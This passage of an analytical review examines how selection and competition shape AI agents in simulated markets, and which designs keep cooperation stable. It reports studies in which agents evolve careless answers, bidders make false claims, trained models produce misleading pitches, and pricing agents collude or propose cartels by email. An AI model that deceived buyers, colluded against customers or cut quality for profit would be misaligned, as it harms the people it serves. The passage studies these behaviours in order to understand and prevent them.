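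The simulation removed agents that went bankrupt, meaning their balance fell below zero. To replace each one, it picked a parent from the five survivors with the highest profit per round, and Claude rewrote the parent's prompt for the newcomer, which inherited no money or memories. In a neutral condition without payments, the simulation removed two agents at random each round and chose the parents at random too. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

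| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round | Agents replaced per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 | 0.74 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 | 1.99 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 | 2 |

The first agents lost money at about the same rate in both markets. In the market that fined errors, an agent that was right 37% of the time lost an average of 215 units per round. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209. At either rate, an agent would go bankrupt in its fifth round. But the prompts that survived were very different. Late prompts included "Double-check your calculations" in the market that fined errors and "Silence is mandatory" in the one that charged for tokens.

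### Correlated traits and the neutral control

No payment in the token market depended on whether an answer was right, but accuracy still fell because it was tied to length. Claude multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps, which uses more tokens. Biologists call traits that change together because of a shared cause "correlated traits." Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between average token use and average accuracy was 0.82. It was 0.78 in the neutral condition, so it came from the model rather than the market.

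The Price equation shows how selection on one trait moves the other. Suppose that an agent's number of descendants, w, falls in a straight line as its token use, t, rises, so that w = k − mt. If a is its accuracy, then

Cov(w, a) = −m Cov(t, a)

The right-hand side is negative whenever longer answers tend to be more accurate. Selection therefore reduces accuracy even though accuracy doesn't appear in the formula for w.

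The neutral condition is harder to interpret. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, which was not significant after Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted for running 12 tests (p = 0.117, or 0.039 before the adjustment). But a test on ten runs can easily miss a real effect, and the 29-point rise may well reflect mutation bias if Claude tends to add detail when it rewrites a prompt.

Comparing the final rounds with each other is therefore safer than comparing them with the first round. The market with fines ended 27 points above the neutral condition, so selection may account for only about half of its 57-point rise. The token market ended 57 points below the neutral condition, about twice its 27-point fall from the first round. Selection there seems to have overcome a bias towards better answers. The estimate for the market with fines is probably too low, because the neutral condition replaced nearly three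 times as many agents, which gave any bias more chances to build up.

The agents couldn't have planned any of this, because they had no information about the payment rule, no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either. When a rewrite happened to discourage written working, the agent using it spent less and stayed solvent, and the simulation copied that agent. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

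This is good evidence for the pessimists' claim that selection can produce harmful agents without any harmful intent. It is equally good evidence that whoever sets the payment rule has a lot of control over the outcome, since the same process produced excellent answers when errors cost money. An operator can still get an unpleasant surprise from a trait the rule doesn't cover.

### Exploitation or poor service?

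Customers in the token market would have paid 100 units per answer, or about 1,000 per correct answer. Good service wasn't possible at that price, because an answer as long as those in the market with fines cost the agent about 443 units and earned 100. The high price per correct answer therefore does not by itself show exploitation.

A higher price could have made both sides better off. If an agent charged 500 for an answer that was right 94% of the time, the customer would pay about 532 per correct answer and the agent would make a profit of 57. A firm that could offer this deal but sold careless answers instead would be exploiting its customers, provided that a correct answer was worth more than 532 to them. The agents in the experiment couldn't set prices, so their behavior is better described as poor service.

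The customers were also imaginary, so nobody used the answers or stopped paying for bad ones, although the answers could have been checked with a calculator. The agents didn't trade with each other either, so the experiment can't show whether selection would make them cheat one another.

### Bidders that rewrote their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows deception much more clearly. Two agents competed for a contract in each of 50 scenarios, and a client chose between them based only on what they wrote. In one scenario, the client wanted an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needed 21 days and the other needed at least $6,500, so neither could honestly promise to meet both the deadline and the budget.

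After a session, one of the bidders reflected on the result and rewrote its own strategy. When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, the average win rate across six models rose from 6% to 37%, and GPT-5's rose from 6% to 48%. False claims were already common before the revision. Bidders made at least one in 88% of sessions before it and 94% afterwards.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The win rates before revision are the same as those from single-proposal contests, whereas revising agents had five turns per session. The bidders whose results appear in the main text won between 16% and 80% of contracts, depending on the pairing, when they debated over several turns without revising. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the longer format. The deception figures for single proposals are also inconsistent. With one turn per session, the share of sessions with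 a lie must equal the share of turns with a lie, but for Qwen they are 88% and 52%.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy without showing that it is one. Only one bidder revised its strategy, and only once, and no agent multiplied or disappeared. To test for stability, they would need to measure how deceptive bidders do against each other and how a rare honest bidder does among them.

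Gemini won every contract in its test when guided towards honesty, although bidders with this guidance still made false claims in about 40% of their turns. Deceptive strategies transferred better to nine new scenarios, where Qwen won 100% with guidance towards deception and 67% with guidance towards honesty. But bidders had little chance to benefit from honesty in this arena. The guidance included a warning that getting caught would ruin a bidder's reputation, yet the client never saw any finished work and so could not catch anyone.

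### Training on what audiences prefer

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used audience approval to train the models themselves. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pairs of sales pitches for real products. Twenty simulated customers chose between the pitches in each pair. One method trained the model to imitate the preferred pitch and discarded the other. The second method also trained the model to predict the customers' comments.

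| Model and training | Change in win rate against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred pitches | +0.08 points | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | +0.52 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, preferred pitches | +6.26 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | +5.93 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The table shows little sign of the trade El and Zou describe, in which models gain competitive success by losing alignment. Qwen's misleading pitches increased the most, by 57% (about five more pitches across 1,024 test products), but its sales hardly changed. Llama's win rate rose by about six percentage points with only one to three extra misleading pitches, far too few to explain the gain. Most of that gain must have come from something else, such as a livelier style or exaggeration too mild for the test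 to flag. The abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deception, but these figures come from different training methods.

Results for social media posts were mixed too. After training on comments, the share of Qwen's posts that contained numbers missing from the source article rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, although its posts also became more popular. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of with short biographies, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language still increased on average, but made-up figures in campaign speeches did not.

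The gain in persuasiveness extended to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. But they saw only the two descriptions, so they were no better able than the simulated customers to notice a false claim.

This training is a form of learning, but it includes a selection step, since only winning texts become training examples. A lottery control would be useful here too. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, so they can't tell whether training on randomly chosen pitches would have made the models equally careless.

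### When sellers copy whatever sells

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much inflated claims harm buyers. AI buyers chose among ten real software tools for collecting Amazon data, seeing only a short description of each. Over 19 rounds, a seller agent for each tool could rewrite its description after seeing every rival's description and sales. The agent's only instruction was to get its tool chosen more often. Tang and colleagues had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which choices would succeed.

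With all five models, sellers claimed more and more features, including some that their tools didn't deliver reliably. With four of the models, buyers still found suitable tools. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied the wording of the most popular tools until the descriptions were nearly alike. Buyers then picked the first tool in 61–79% of cases, and their success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% they would get by choosing at random.

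No seller went bankrupt or multiplied, but successful wording spread from one description to another. The weakest tools benefited most. Buyers never chose them at first, but by the end chose them at least a quarter of the time. In the other markets, only the restraint of the sellers' models protected buyers. That restraint was easy to produce, since adding one sentence asking for accurate claims kept Gemini's exaggeration mild.

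### Cooperation at the customer's expense

Sellers can also harm customers by cooperating with each other. Suppose two sellers serve ten customers, who each buy one unit a week from whichever seller is cheaper. Each unit costs the seller 4. If both charge 8, they split the customers and earn 20 each per week. If one drops its price to 7, it serves all ten customers and earns 30, while the other earns nothing. If both charge 7, each earns 15.

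This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation means keeping the price high. Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation if the chance of another week is at least 2/3. Reciprocity can therefore protect a cartel from price cuts, just as it can protect honest traders from cheats. But the customers together pay 10 more a week than they would if both sellers charged 7, and the sellers gain the same amount. An operator who measured only cooperation between sellers would think the market was healthy.

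Language models can learn to charge more than competing sellers would without being told to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two pricing agents told to maximize long-term profit soon did this, though they could communicate only through their prices. Concern about price wars was part of the reason. When the experimenters replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices.

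*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) studied what happens when a language model repeatedly improves sellers' instructions. Two GPT-5.2 agents with the same extra instructions set prices for 30 periods in each of four simulated markets. Another language model then read the records and revised the shared instructions to increase total profit. It did this three times.

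The agents were already charging more than the competitive price before any revision of their instructions. Total profit didn't change significantly afterwards, but each seller's profit moved closer to its share under a monopoly (p = 0.03). If Tian compared each of the three later rounds with the first, a simple correction for multiple tests would raise the p-value to about 0.09. The revised instructions included advice to keep a steady discount relative to the rival and to raise prices when the rival did. Similar behavior appeared in four new markets. The experiment suggests that revision made existing collusion steadier, but not that it made customers pay more.

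It also doesn't show that selection favors collusion, because no prompts competed with each other and the revising model was trying to increase the two sellers' combined profit. If each seller had its own prompt and an operator copied the prompt that earned more, a prompt that undercut its rival might spread instead.

Sellers that can message each other sometimes openly propose collusion. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent suggested that several operators all charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. False claims, manipulation, collusion or threats appeared in 12.6% of the emails, and false claims were the most common.

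These agents kept their cash and stock all year, but nobody copied the winners. Li and colleagues found that a model's profit when it ran a business alone didn't predict how often it sent such emails. To learn whether selection would favor the emails, one would need to compare how often each agent sent them with its profit in the competitive market, since that profit would determine who got copied.

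### What buyers could check

| Study | What the process kept or revised | Who lost out | Could buyers check before paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Prompts of profitable agents | Imaginary customers in the token market | No buyers, but one market fined every error |
| Ying and colleagues | One bidder's strategy, revised once | Clients and more honest bidders | No |
| El and Zou | Texts that audiences preferred | Customers, voters and readers | No |
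| Tian | Instructions shared by two sellers | Customers paying more than the competitive price | Quality wasn't the problem |

Of the four experiments, only Pilgrim and colleagues' included both selection among agents and a control without it. It was also the only one to compare a market that penalized every error with one that penalized none, and accuracy differed by 84 percentage points between them. In the bidding and sales experiments, buyers judged sellers only by their words, so a false claim worked as well as an equally convincing true one.

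Sellers may cheat even when buyers will find out after the sale. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which buyers learned an item's quality after buying it and could rate the seller. A seller earned $4 from honestly selling a high-quality item, but $6 from passing off a cheap item as a good one, which cost the buyer $4. With ratings alone, about 13% of sales were fraudulent. When sellers could also back their claims with a deposit that a cheated buyer could collect, the share fell to about 3%.

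*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies markets where experts know more than their customers about the service the customers need. It found that making the service verifiable improved efficiency among people but not among AI agents. Fraud by AI experts depended much more on their objectives, and the fraud rate was often close to either 0% or 100%.

Checks can also be too rare to change what selection favors. Suppose the token market had also fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer a customer caught. Judging by the averages from the two markets, a careful answer costs 283 units more in tokens than a careless one, but it is wrong 6% of the time instead of 90%. Careful agents would do better only if customers checked more than about two-thirds of answers. A larger fine would reduce the share of answers customers need to check, but only up to a point,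 because an agent can't pay more than it has.

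## Environment designs that keep cooperation stable

A fine deters a careless seller only if the seller expects to lose more from it than carelessness saves. The same test applies to designs that use no fines. In the donation game, a defector saves c. If each defection also costs it a future benefit b with probability p, defecting stops paying when

pb > c

If helping adds b = 3 to the recipient's payoff and takes c = 1 from the helper's, cooperation is stable only when the probability p is above c/b, or one third. When the same agents deal with each other repeatedly, p is the chance that they meet again, and this is the condition for tit-for-tat. When agents share records, p is the chance that the next partner knows about a defection and withholds help because of it. Other designs change which agents meet, how much defectors are penalized, or which agents get copied.

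### Four designs, six models

*CoopEval* compares four designs while keeping the players and games the same. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All had instructions to maximize their own points. They played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game between an investor and a business, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other.

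In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Design | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Average of all four games | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition with the same partners | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, showing a partner's own past games | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.321 | No figure |
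| Reputation, also showing the games of past partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.227 | No figure |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

For the last column, each model started with an equal share of the population, and the replicator dynamics ran for 1,000 steps. With no mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that cooperated well earned the most and took over the population. The copying rule was the same in every case, so the change in which models selection favored came from the design of the games.

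The reputation figures are missing because the replicator dynamics require knowing what each model earns against each combination of opponents. With reputation, agents change partners every round, so a model's score depends on the whole pool of players, and the researchers couldn't build a sensible payoff table. This gap is unfortunate because an open market with many strangers is where an operator would want to use reputation.

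The scores above 0.99 are also weaker evidence of stability than they look. Selection could only choose among six fixed models, so no new exploiter could appear, no harmless mutant could make it easier for one to spread, and agents did not inherit wealth or private notes. The result shows that these designs reward the more cooperative of today's models, but not that they would keep cooperation stable for 500 epochs among agents whose prompts keep changing.

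In theory, all four designs allow an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, so agents still have to find the better one. Tewolde, who led the study, suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that some designs are easier for a language model to understand. A contract states the new incentives openly, and a mediator leaves an agent one main decision, whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to read a history, guess what it predicts and decide how to respond. Tewolde adds that the study tested particular versions of each design and that other versions might rank differently.

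### Repetition and reputation

Repetition requires only persistent names and a short memory of past play. In this test, as in Willis and colleagues' study of groups, it worked less well with more players. Cooperation was much lower in the three-player public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game, before they had seen any other player defect.

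An agent with many partners at once may receive junk from one and retaliate against another. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) found that such spillovers make reciprocity harder to sustain and require more forgiveness (*Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*). Keeping separate notes on each partner should help, as long as the agent consults the right ones.

Reputation should in principle replace repeated meetings, because a cheat that never meets its victim again still meets agents that can read its record. But it is hard to decide what counts as a bad record. Suppose A refuses to help a known cheat. A list of only A's moves shows a defection, and the next partner may punish A for it. If the list also shows what the cheat did earlier, the next partner can see that A's refusal was justified. The longer record should therefore work better in theory, but the models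 did slightly worse with it.

They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. No one has a record in the first round, so this may partly reflect a general decline in cooperation over time. But if partners do treat a cooperative record as worse than no record, even an honest agent would benefit from changing its name after every swap.

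Reputation worked better in the prisoner's dilemma when the record was shorter or the game was less likely to continue. A shorter record may be easier to read, but the second result is harder to explain, because a lower chance of future rounds should make cooperation less attractive. Reputation can work among language models, as Vallinder and Hughes's three successful Claude runs suggest, but it seems too unreliable to be a market's only defense against exploitation.

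### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a third party that makes moves for any agent that delegates to it, following a rule that everyone can read in advance. In the donation game, a good rule is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. If both delegate, each earns b − c, or 2 with the usual values of b = 3 and c = 1. If only one delegates, the other earns nothing by defecting and loses 1 by cooperating. Delegating never earns less than defecting directly, and it earns more if the partner also delegates.

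This works even between strangers that will never meet again, and the agents need no memory. But the mediator must be able to carry out the move itself. In the market of 100 agents, it would have to hold both data sets and release them together, and it couldn't guarantee good data unless it could recognize junk.

Agents can also fail to use a good mediator. GPT-4o scored only 0.243 under mediation, and it sometimes chose at random to "stay unpredictable" even after recognizing that delegating was the best move. The models also had to propose and vote on the mediators themselves, and GPT-4o's proposals were likely to fail in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. An operator could avoid failed proposals by supplying a tested mediator.

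Contracts change the payoffs directly. Suppose an agent that sends junk has to pay its partner 2. Defecting then saves 1 but costs 2, so cooperating is better no matter what the partner does. Any payment above c, the amount an agent saves by defecting, is enough. Someone has to verify the delivery and collect the payment, and the contract doesn't deter an agent that has no money to pay.

An agent can also use a contract to exploit another agent. Suppose the contract also requires A to transfer 1.5 to B whenever both cooperate. A then earns 0.5 and B earns 3.5, whereas each would earn 2 from cooperating without the transfer. A may still accept, because mutual defection would give it nothing. Both agents cooperate in every round, so measuring how often they cooperate would not reveal the exploitation.

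Something similar may have happened in *CoopEval*. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.557. In the public goods game, Claude earned 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets if nobody contributes, though this figure is rough because it varied widely over three repetitions. *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, and reports that the problem usually disappeared as selection removed GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which sometimes defected.

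Such unfairness doesn't show up in the average score, since contracts only move points between players. An operator should look at who gains from the contracts, or allow only a few standard ones. Even fair contracts can harm outsiders, for example if sellers use them to enforce a cartel.

### Assortment and networks

Mediators and contracts change what happens when two agents meet. Assortment changes which agents meet. Suppose that each agent meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population, of whom a share x cooperate. In the one-shot donation game, the average payoffs are

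cooperator: b(r + (1 − r)x) − c

defector: b(1 − r)x

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves rb − c, so cooperation spreads when

rb > c

Whether cooperation spreads doesn't depend on the share of cooperators. If cooperating gives the recipient b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the cooperator, even a single cooperator can start to spread when assortment (r) is above one third, and the agents don't need to remember or recognize anyone. But that is a lot of assortment for a market of strangers.

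Repetition reduces the amount needed. In a ten-round game, a rare tit-for-tat player earns 20 from its own kind and loses 1 to each defector. It does better than the defectors around it if

20r − (1 − r) > 0

which requires r to be above only 1/21, or about 5%. Without assortment, the market needed seven tit-for-tat players before selection would favor them.

*Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012) examines repetition and assortment together, allowing an unlimited range of strategies. With repetition alone, populations kept moving between cooperation and defection and spent considerably more time in defection. Adding a small amount of assortment led to high levels of cooperation, which agents maintained through conditional strategies.

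The simple calculation suggests that assortment helps mostly by restoring cooperation after it collapses. In the earlier example, defectors could invade once unconditional cooperators made up 63% of the population. With 5% assortment, defectors meet each other more often, but this raises the threshold only to 67%. Cooperation can therefore still collapse, although a few tit-for-tat players can then rebuild it much more easily than without assortment.

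An operator could create assortment by having copies deal mostly with their parents and siblings. This would help honest lineages, while cheats would mostly meet other cheats. Letting agents pick out similar partners themselves is riskier, because cheats can imitate whatever signal the honest agents use. In further experiments that Tewolde describes, language models generally cooperated more when they received a higher score for their similarity to the other player. But they reacted in much the same way whether the score was arbitrary or came from a meaningful test, so an exploiter could gain a lot by forging a high score.

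Networks can also keep cooperators together if each agent deals only with its neighbors and its copies settle nearby. According to a well-known rule, cooperation can spread when the benefit of helping one neighbor, b, exceeds the cost of that help, c, multiplied by the number of neighbors. With b = 3 and c = 1, agents could have at most two neighbors.

Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019) point out in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* that experiments with people seem to confirm this rule, but that the models behind it assume players imitate more successful neighbors, which people in the experiments didn't do. Another experiment with people, the starting point for *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), found similar levels of cooperation on different kinds of network.

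The objection about imitation matters less for AI agents, because a script can copy successful neighbors even if no agent would choose to imitate them. But whether a network helps depends on how the script copies agents. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007), in *Direct reciprocity on graphs*, found that under two common copying rules, reciprocity is harder to keep stable on a network than in a fully mixed population. In one, a successful agent produces a copy that replaces a neighbor, and in the other, an agent compares its payoff with a neighbor's and may switch strategy. The market's script copies the richest agents wherever they are, and if it also places their copies at random, a network won't bring relatives together.

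*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026) tested networks of 50 GPT-4o agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their strategies were prompts, which multiplied and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation survived on every network and was highest on scale-free networks, where a few agents have many connections and most have few. It swung wildly when every agent was linked to every other, or when all agents were linked only to one central agent.

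The language of the prompts also affected cooperation. Populations with Hindi prompts drifted toward defection, those with French prompts were the most volatile, and those with English prompts kept a balanced mix of strategies. The payoffs were the same in every language, so the way GPT-4o writes or interprets prompts in each one must have contributed. More cooperative agents had higher fitness on most of the networks. If that was also true in the Hindi populations, mutation bias is a likely cause of their drift. An operator would then have to fix the rewording step, because a better network wouldn't remove the bias.

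### Leaving a bad partner

Agents can also create assortment themselves by staying with honest partners and leaving cheats. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) cites earlier work in which cooperation prevailed when individuals could change their social ties.

Leaving protects the victim, but it doesn't hurt a cheat that can find a new victim immediately. Suppose that honest pairs stay together, and that a cheat takes b once and then needs d rounds to find another partner. The cheat earns b/(1 + d) per round on average, while a settled honest agent earns b − c. Cheating therefore fails if

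d > c/(b − c)

With b = 3 and c = 1, the break-even search time is half a round. If the search takes one round, the cheat earns 1.5 per round. An honest agent that also searches for one round but then keeps its partner for ten earns about 1.8 per round.

A delay between partners can thus be useful, even though it looks wasteful. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes similar economic models, in which either side can end a relationship and new partners know nothing about each other's past. Cooperation lasts in these models only if starting again leaves a participant worse off than staying. One way to ensure this is for new partners to begin with small deals and gradually increase them.

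Fast turnover weakens this design. If the script deletes agents often, honest agents also spend much of their time searching for partners. If relationships last two rounds and a search takes one, an honest agent earns 1.33 per round and a cheat earns 1.5. It is also unclear how well language models would judge when to leave. An agent that leaves after every accidental failure would waste time on searches. Popular honest agents may also have no room for new partners, which would leave newcomers to deal with the cheats.

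### Who pays for punishment?

A victim loses little by leaving a cheat, but in a shared project it may be unable to leave or exclude the cheat without also cutting off the other members. Punishment can target one member of a group. If a punisher gives up k of its own payoff to make a defector lose more than it gained, defection no longer benefits the defector. But agents that cooperate without punishing get the same protection and keep k, so selection favors these free riders over the punishers as long as there are defectors to punish.

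Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, studied this problem using the diner's dilemma, in which people who have agreed to split a restaurant bill each choose a cheap or an expensive meal. Anyone who orders the expensive meal passes part of its price on to the others.

Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B dined in two groups of four. Each had one of four strategies:

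- Punishers ordered the cheap meal and punished anyone who didn't.
- Easygoing cooperators ordered the cheap meal but never punished.
- Moralists ordered the cheap meal and punished both defectors and those who failed to punish.
- Reluctant cooperators ordered the expensive meal until somebody punished them, and then cooperated for good.

After each meal, agents could copy each other's strategies under the same kind of imitation rule as in Willis and colleagues' study of groups. Two starting populations each went through ten meals under three sets of penalties.

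| Penalties | Start with two reluctant cooperators | Start with three reluctant cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Left to the language model | Reluctant cooperators took over by the second meal | Reluctant cooperators became dominant |
| Punisher pays 1, target loses 3 | Moralists and punishers displaced them | Moralists took over |
| Punisher pays 1, target loses 6 | Moralists took over | Moralists and punishers displaced them |

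Operators should probably set penalties themselves, because the model apparently chose penalties that were too weak. Moralists also deter free riders. An easygoing cooperator saves 1 by not punishing a defector, but loses 3 or 6 if a moralist then punishes the cooperator.

The study is small, with one run per condition, and Warnakulasuriya and colleagues call it preliminary. Its conditions also favored punishment. Punishers and moralists made up at least half of each starting population, so the study doesn't show how a few punishers could become established. No strategy kept defecting after being punished, as a determined exploiter might.

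Punishment can also break down after it has stopped defection. When nobody defects, there is nobody to punish, so moralists, punishers and easygoing cooperators all earn the same. Easygoing cooperators can then become common by drift, just as unconditional cooperators do among tit-for-tat players. An operator could prevent this by regularly adding test defectors, or by punishing defectors itself.

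Punishment can also enforce a bad rule. The study builds on Boyd and Richerson's 1992 model in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Moralists could keep a cartel together by punishing any seller that cuts its price and any seller that doesn't punish the price cutter.

### The price of a new name

Reputation, partner choice and most kinds of punishment fail if a cheat can come back under a new name. Friedman and Resnick studied how much cooperation can survive when new names are free. In their model, players meet at random, occasionally make mistakes, and can see the history of every name. Newcomers replace a share α of players in each period.

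Cooperation is possible if newcomers "pay their dues." Veterans cooperate with each other but often defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. A cheat that changes its name has to pay the dues again, so it's better off behaving well under its old name. On a scale where full cooperation pays 1 per period, the average payoff is about

1 − α/(2 − α)

If 5% of the players leave each period, as in the market, this is 0.974. If 25% leave, it is 0.857. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population no equilibrium does substantially better, even with much more complicated rules. If everyone trusts strangers, cheats will keep returning under new identities.

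The loss is small when turnover is low, but it falls on agents that have done nothing wrong. At 5% turnover, a veteran defects against a newcomer about 54% of the time, which is a policy of exploiting newcomers by the definition used here. This could be especially harmful in the market, where the script deletes the poorest agents and might remove honest newcomers before they become veterans.

An entry fee is a simpler way to make new names costly. Feldman and Chuang (2005), in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how large it must be. Their cheat always defects and takes a new name after every round, so tit-for-tat players always treat it as a stranger and cooperate. If T is the payoff from cheating a cooperator, R the payoff from mutual cooperation and w the chance of another round, tit-for-tat resists the cheat when the fee C satisfies

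C > (T − R)/w

With T = 5, R = 3 and w = 0.9, the fee has to be above 2.2. Making tit-for-tat more suspicious doesn't replace the fee, because if names are free, the cheat can invade as long as tit-for-tat players ever cooperate with strangers. In Feldman and Chuang's model, agents that rely on shared records can resist the cheat without a fee, but only if they help strangers less than half the time, so honest strangers lose out again.

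The right fee for a new name is hard to set when some agents are much richer than others. Friedman and Resnick show that a fee high enough to deter the rich can keep the poor out, while a lower fee may not deter the rich at all. When a script selects agents by balance, the fee matters even if a rich cheat doesn't mind paying it, because a fee of 2.2 lowers its balance by as much as a poor cheat's. But a rich cheat can pay for many new names from its savings before its balance falls far enough for deletion, while an honest copy that starts with nothing can't pay even once.

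Friedman and Resnick propose names that users cannot replace. A trusted issuer certifies one name per person in each market, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature so that it never sees the name. Other users can follow the name's record without learning who is behind it. Agents that choose ordinary, replaceable names give others a reason not to trust them.

Whoever issues names to AI agents has to decide what counts as one participant. If every copy gets its own name, an operator can create as many identities as it likes. Issuing one name per operator prevents this and gives operators a reason not to copy agents that cheat, but it also makes honest agents share the blame when the operator's other agents cheat. Issuing one name per lineage is a compromise, although the issuer would need reliable records of which agents were copied from which.

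Even permanent names don't restrain an agent that expects to disappear soon, because a bad reputation won't hurt it later. Friedman and Resnick mention a model in which people can sell their names when they leave, which gives them a reason to keep a good reputation to the end. In a market of AI agents, a name that passes to an agent's copies could have the same effect, as long as the agent or its operator cares about those copies.

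### Limiting what agents keep

Savings can keep an exploiter ahead long after its victims have gone. In the earlier example, a defector's savings kept it ahead for five weeks after its earnings fell from 30 a week to 3, while honest agents earned 20 throughout. If every balance instead shrinks by 20% each week before new earnings are added, the defector's lead after ten weeks of cheating is about 45 rather than 100, and it stays ahead for only one week after its earnings fall.

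Decay in agents' balances does not stop selection for exploitation while exploiters still earn more than cooperators, because an exploiter that earns 30 a week will outrank a cooperator that earns 20 at any rate of decay. Decay only limits how long past earnings affect an agent's rank. The operator could get much the same effect by ranking agents on recent earnings without reducing their balances.

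If balances are capped at 200 and agents have no running costs, every agent eventually reaches the cap and stays there, so the script can't use balances to distinguish honest agents from retired cheats. With running costs of 10 a week, a retired cheat earning 3 a week soon falls below the cap, while honest agents stay at it.

Both rules also weaken honest agents by leaving them less money to survive a bad deal, pay for a new name or put down a deposit. In Chadefaux and Helbing's model, cooperators won only when they could accumulate wealth, which is another reason for caution. This evidence comes from simple programs on a grid, so it doesn't show how language models would behave if they knew their savings would shrink. They might become less interested in hoarding, or try to make quick profits before the next reduction.

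Resetting memories can stop parasitic notes. In the earlier example, the number of copies of a note increases by a third each week. If the operator wipes the memories of a randomly chosen quarter of the agents every week, the number of copies stays constant, because 4/3 × 3/4 = 1. Wiping more than a quarter makes the note die out, unless it also survives in a shared file.

The same resets make agents forget who cheated them. In a market with 50 swaps per agent each week, two agents have about an 83% chance of meeting again before the script deletes one of them. The chance falls to about 57% if they must also meet before the victim's memory is wiped, which is still well above the one third that tit-for-tat needs.

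Selective deletion might do less damage than a full reset. Liu and colleagues found that models became more cooperative when a record of cooperation replaced most of their long history. But erasing only the bad memories would also erase the evidence against cheats. Keeping records of the most recent dealings with each partner, and deleting notes that contain requests to pass them on, seems safer than a full reset or an unlimited memory.

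### Changing who gets copied

An operator can reward cooperation without changing the swaps at all, as in the earlier example of copying the agents whose partners earned the most. A milder rule ranks agents by their own earnings plus a share s of what their partners gain from them. A cooperator pays c and gets credit for sb, so cooperation spreads if

sb > c

This is the assortment rule with s in place of r. If b = 3, c = 1 and s = 0.5, cooperators earn half a point more per swap than defectors, even if no two agents meet twice. The agents can remain entirely selfish, because the rule changes what they need to do to leave copies.

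The script has to measure what partners actually gained. If it relies on ratings, agents can earn copies through flattery or by trading favorable reviews. If it counts gross payments, two agents can pass the same money back and forth and appear to help each other. It should therefore count net gains, and value the data by how well it works when somebody uses it. It also has to count harm to outsiders, or it will reward sellers that help each other overcharge customers.

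The strongest evidence for this kind of control is Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, where the payment rule had a large effect on accuracy. Wang, Hughes and colleagues' results on selecting whole groups also support it. Neither experiment allowed prompts to evolve to fake the benefit that the copying rule rewards. Testing for such faking is the most important next step, since agents have many chances to discover it in a long run.

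### The designs compared

| Design | What must persist | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Names and a short memory of each partner | *CoopEval*: 0.587 before selection, 0.992 after | Groups in which nobody can retaliate against one member |
| Reputation | Names and a shared record | *CoopEval*: 0.321 at best, with no figure after selection | Models misread records, and cheats change names |
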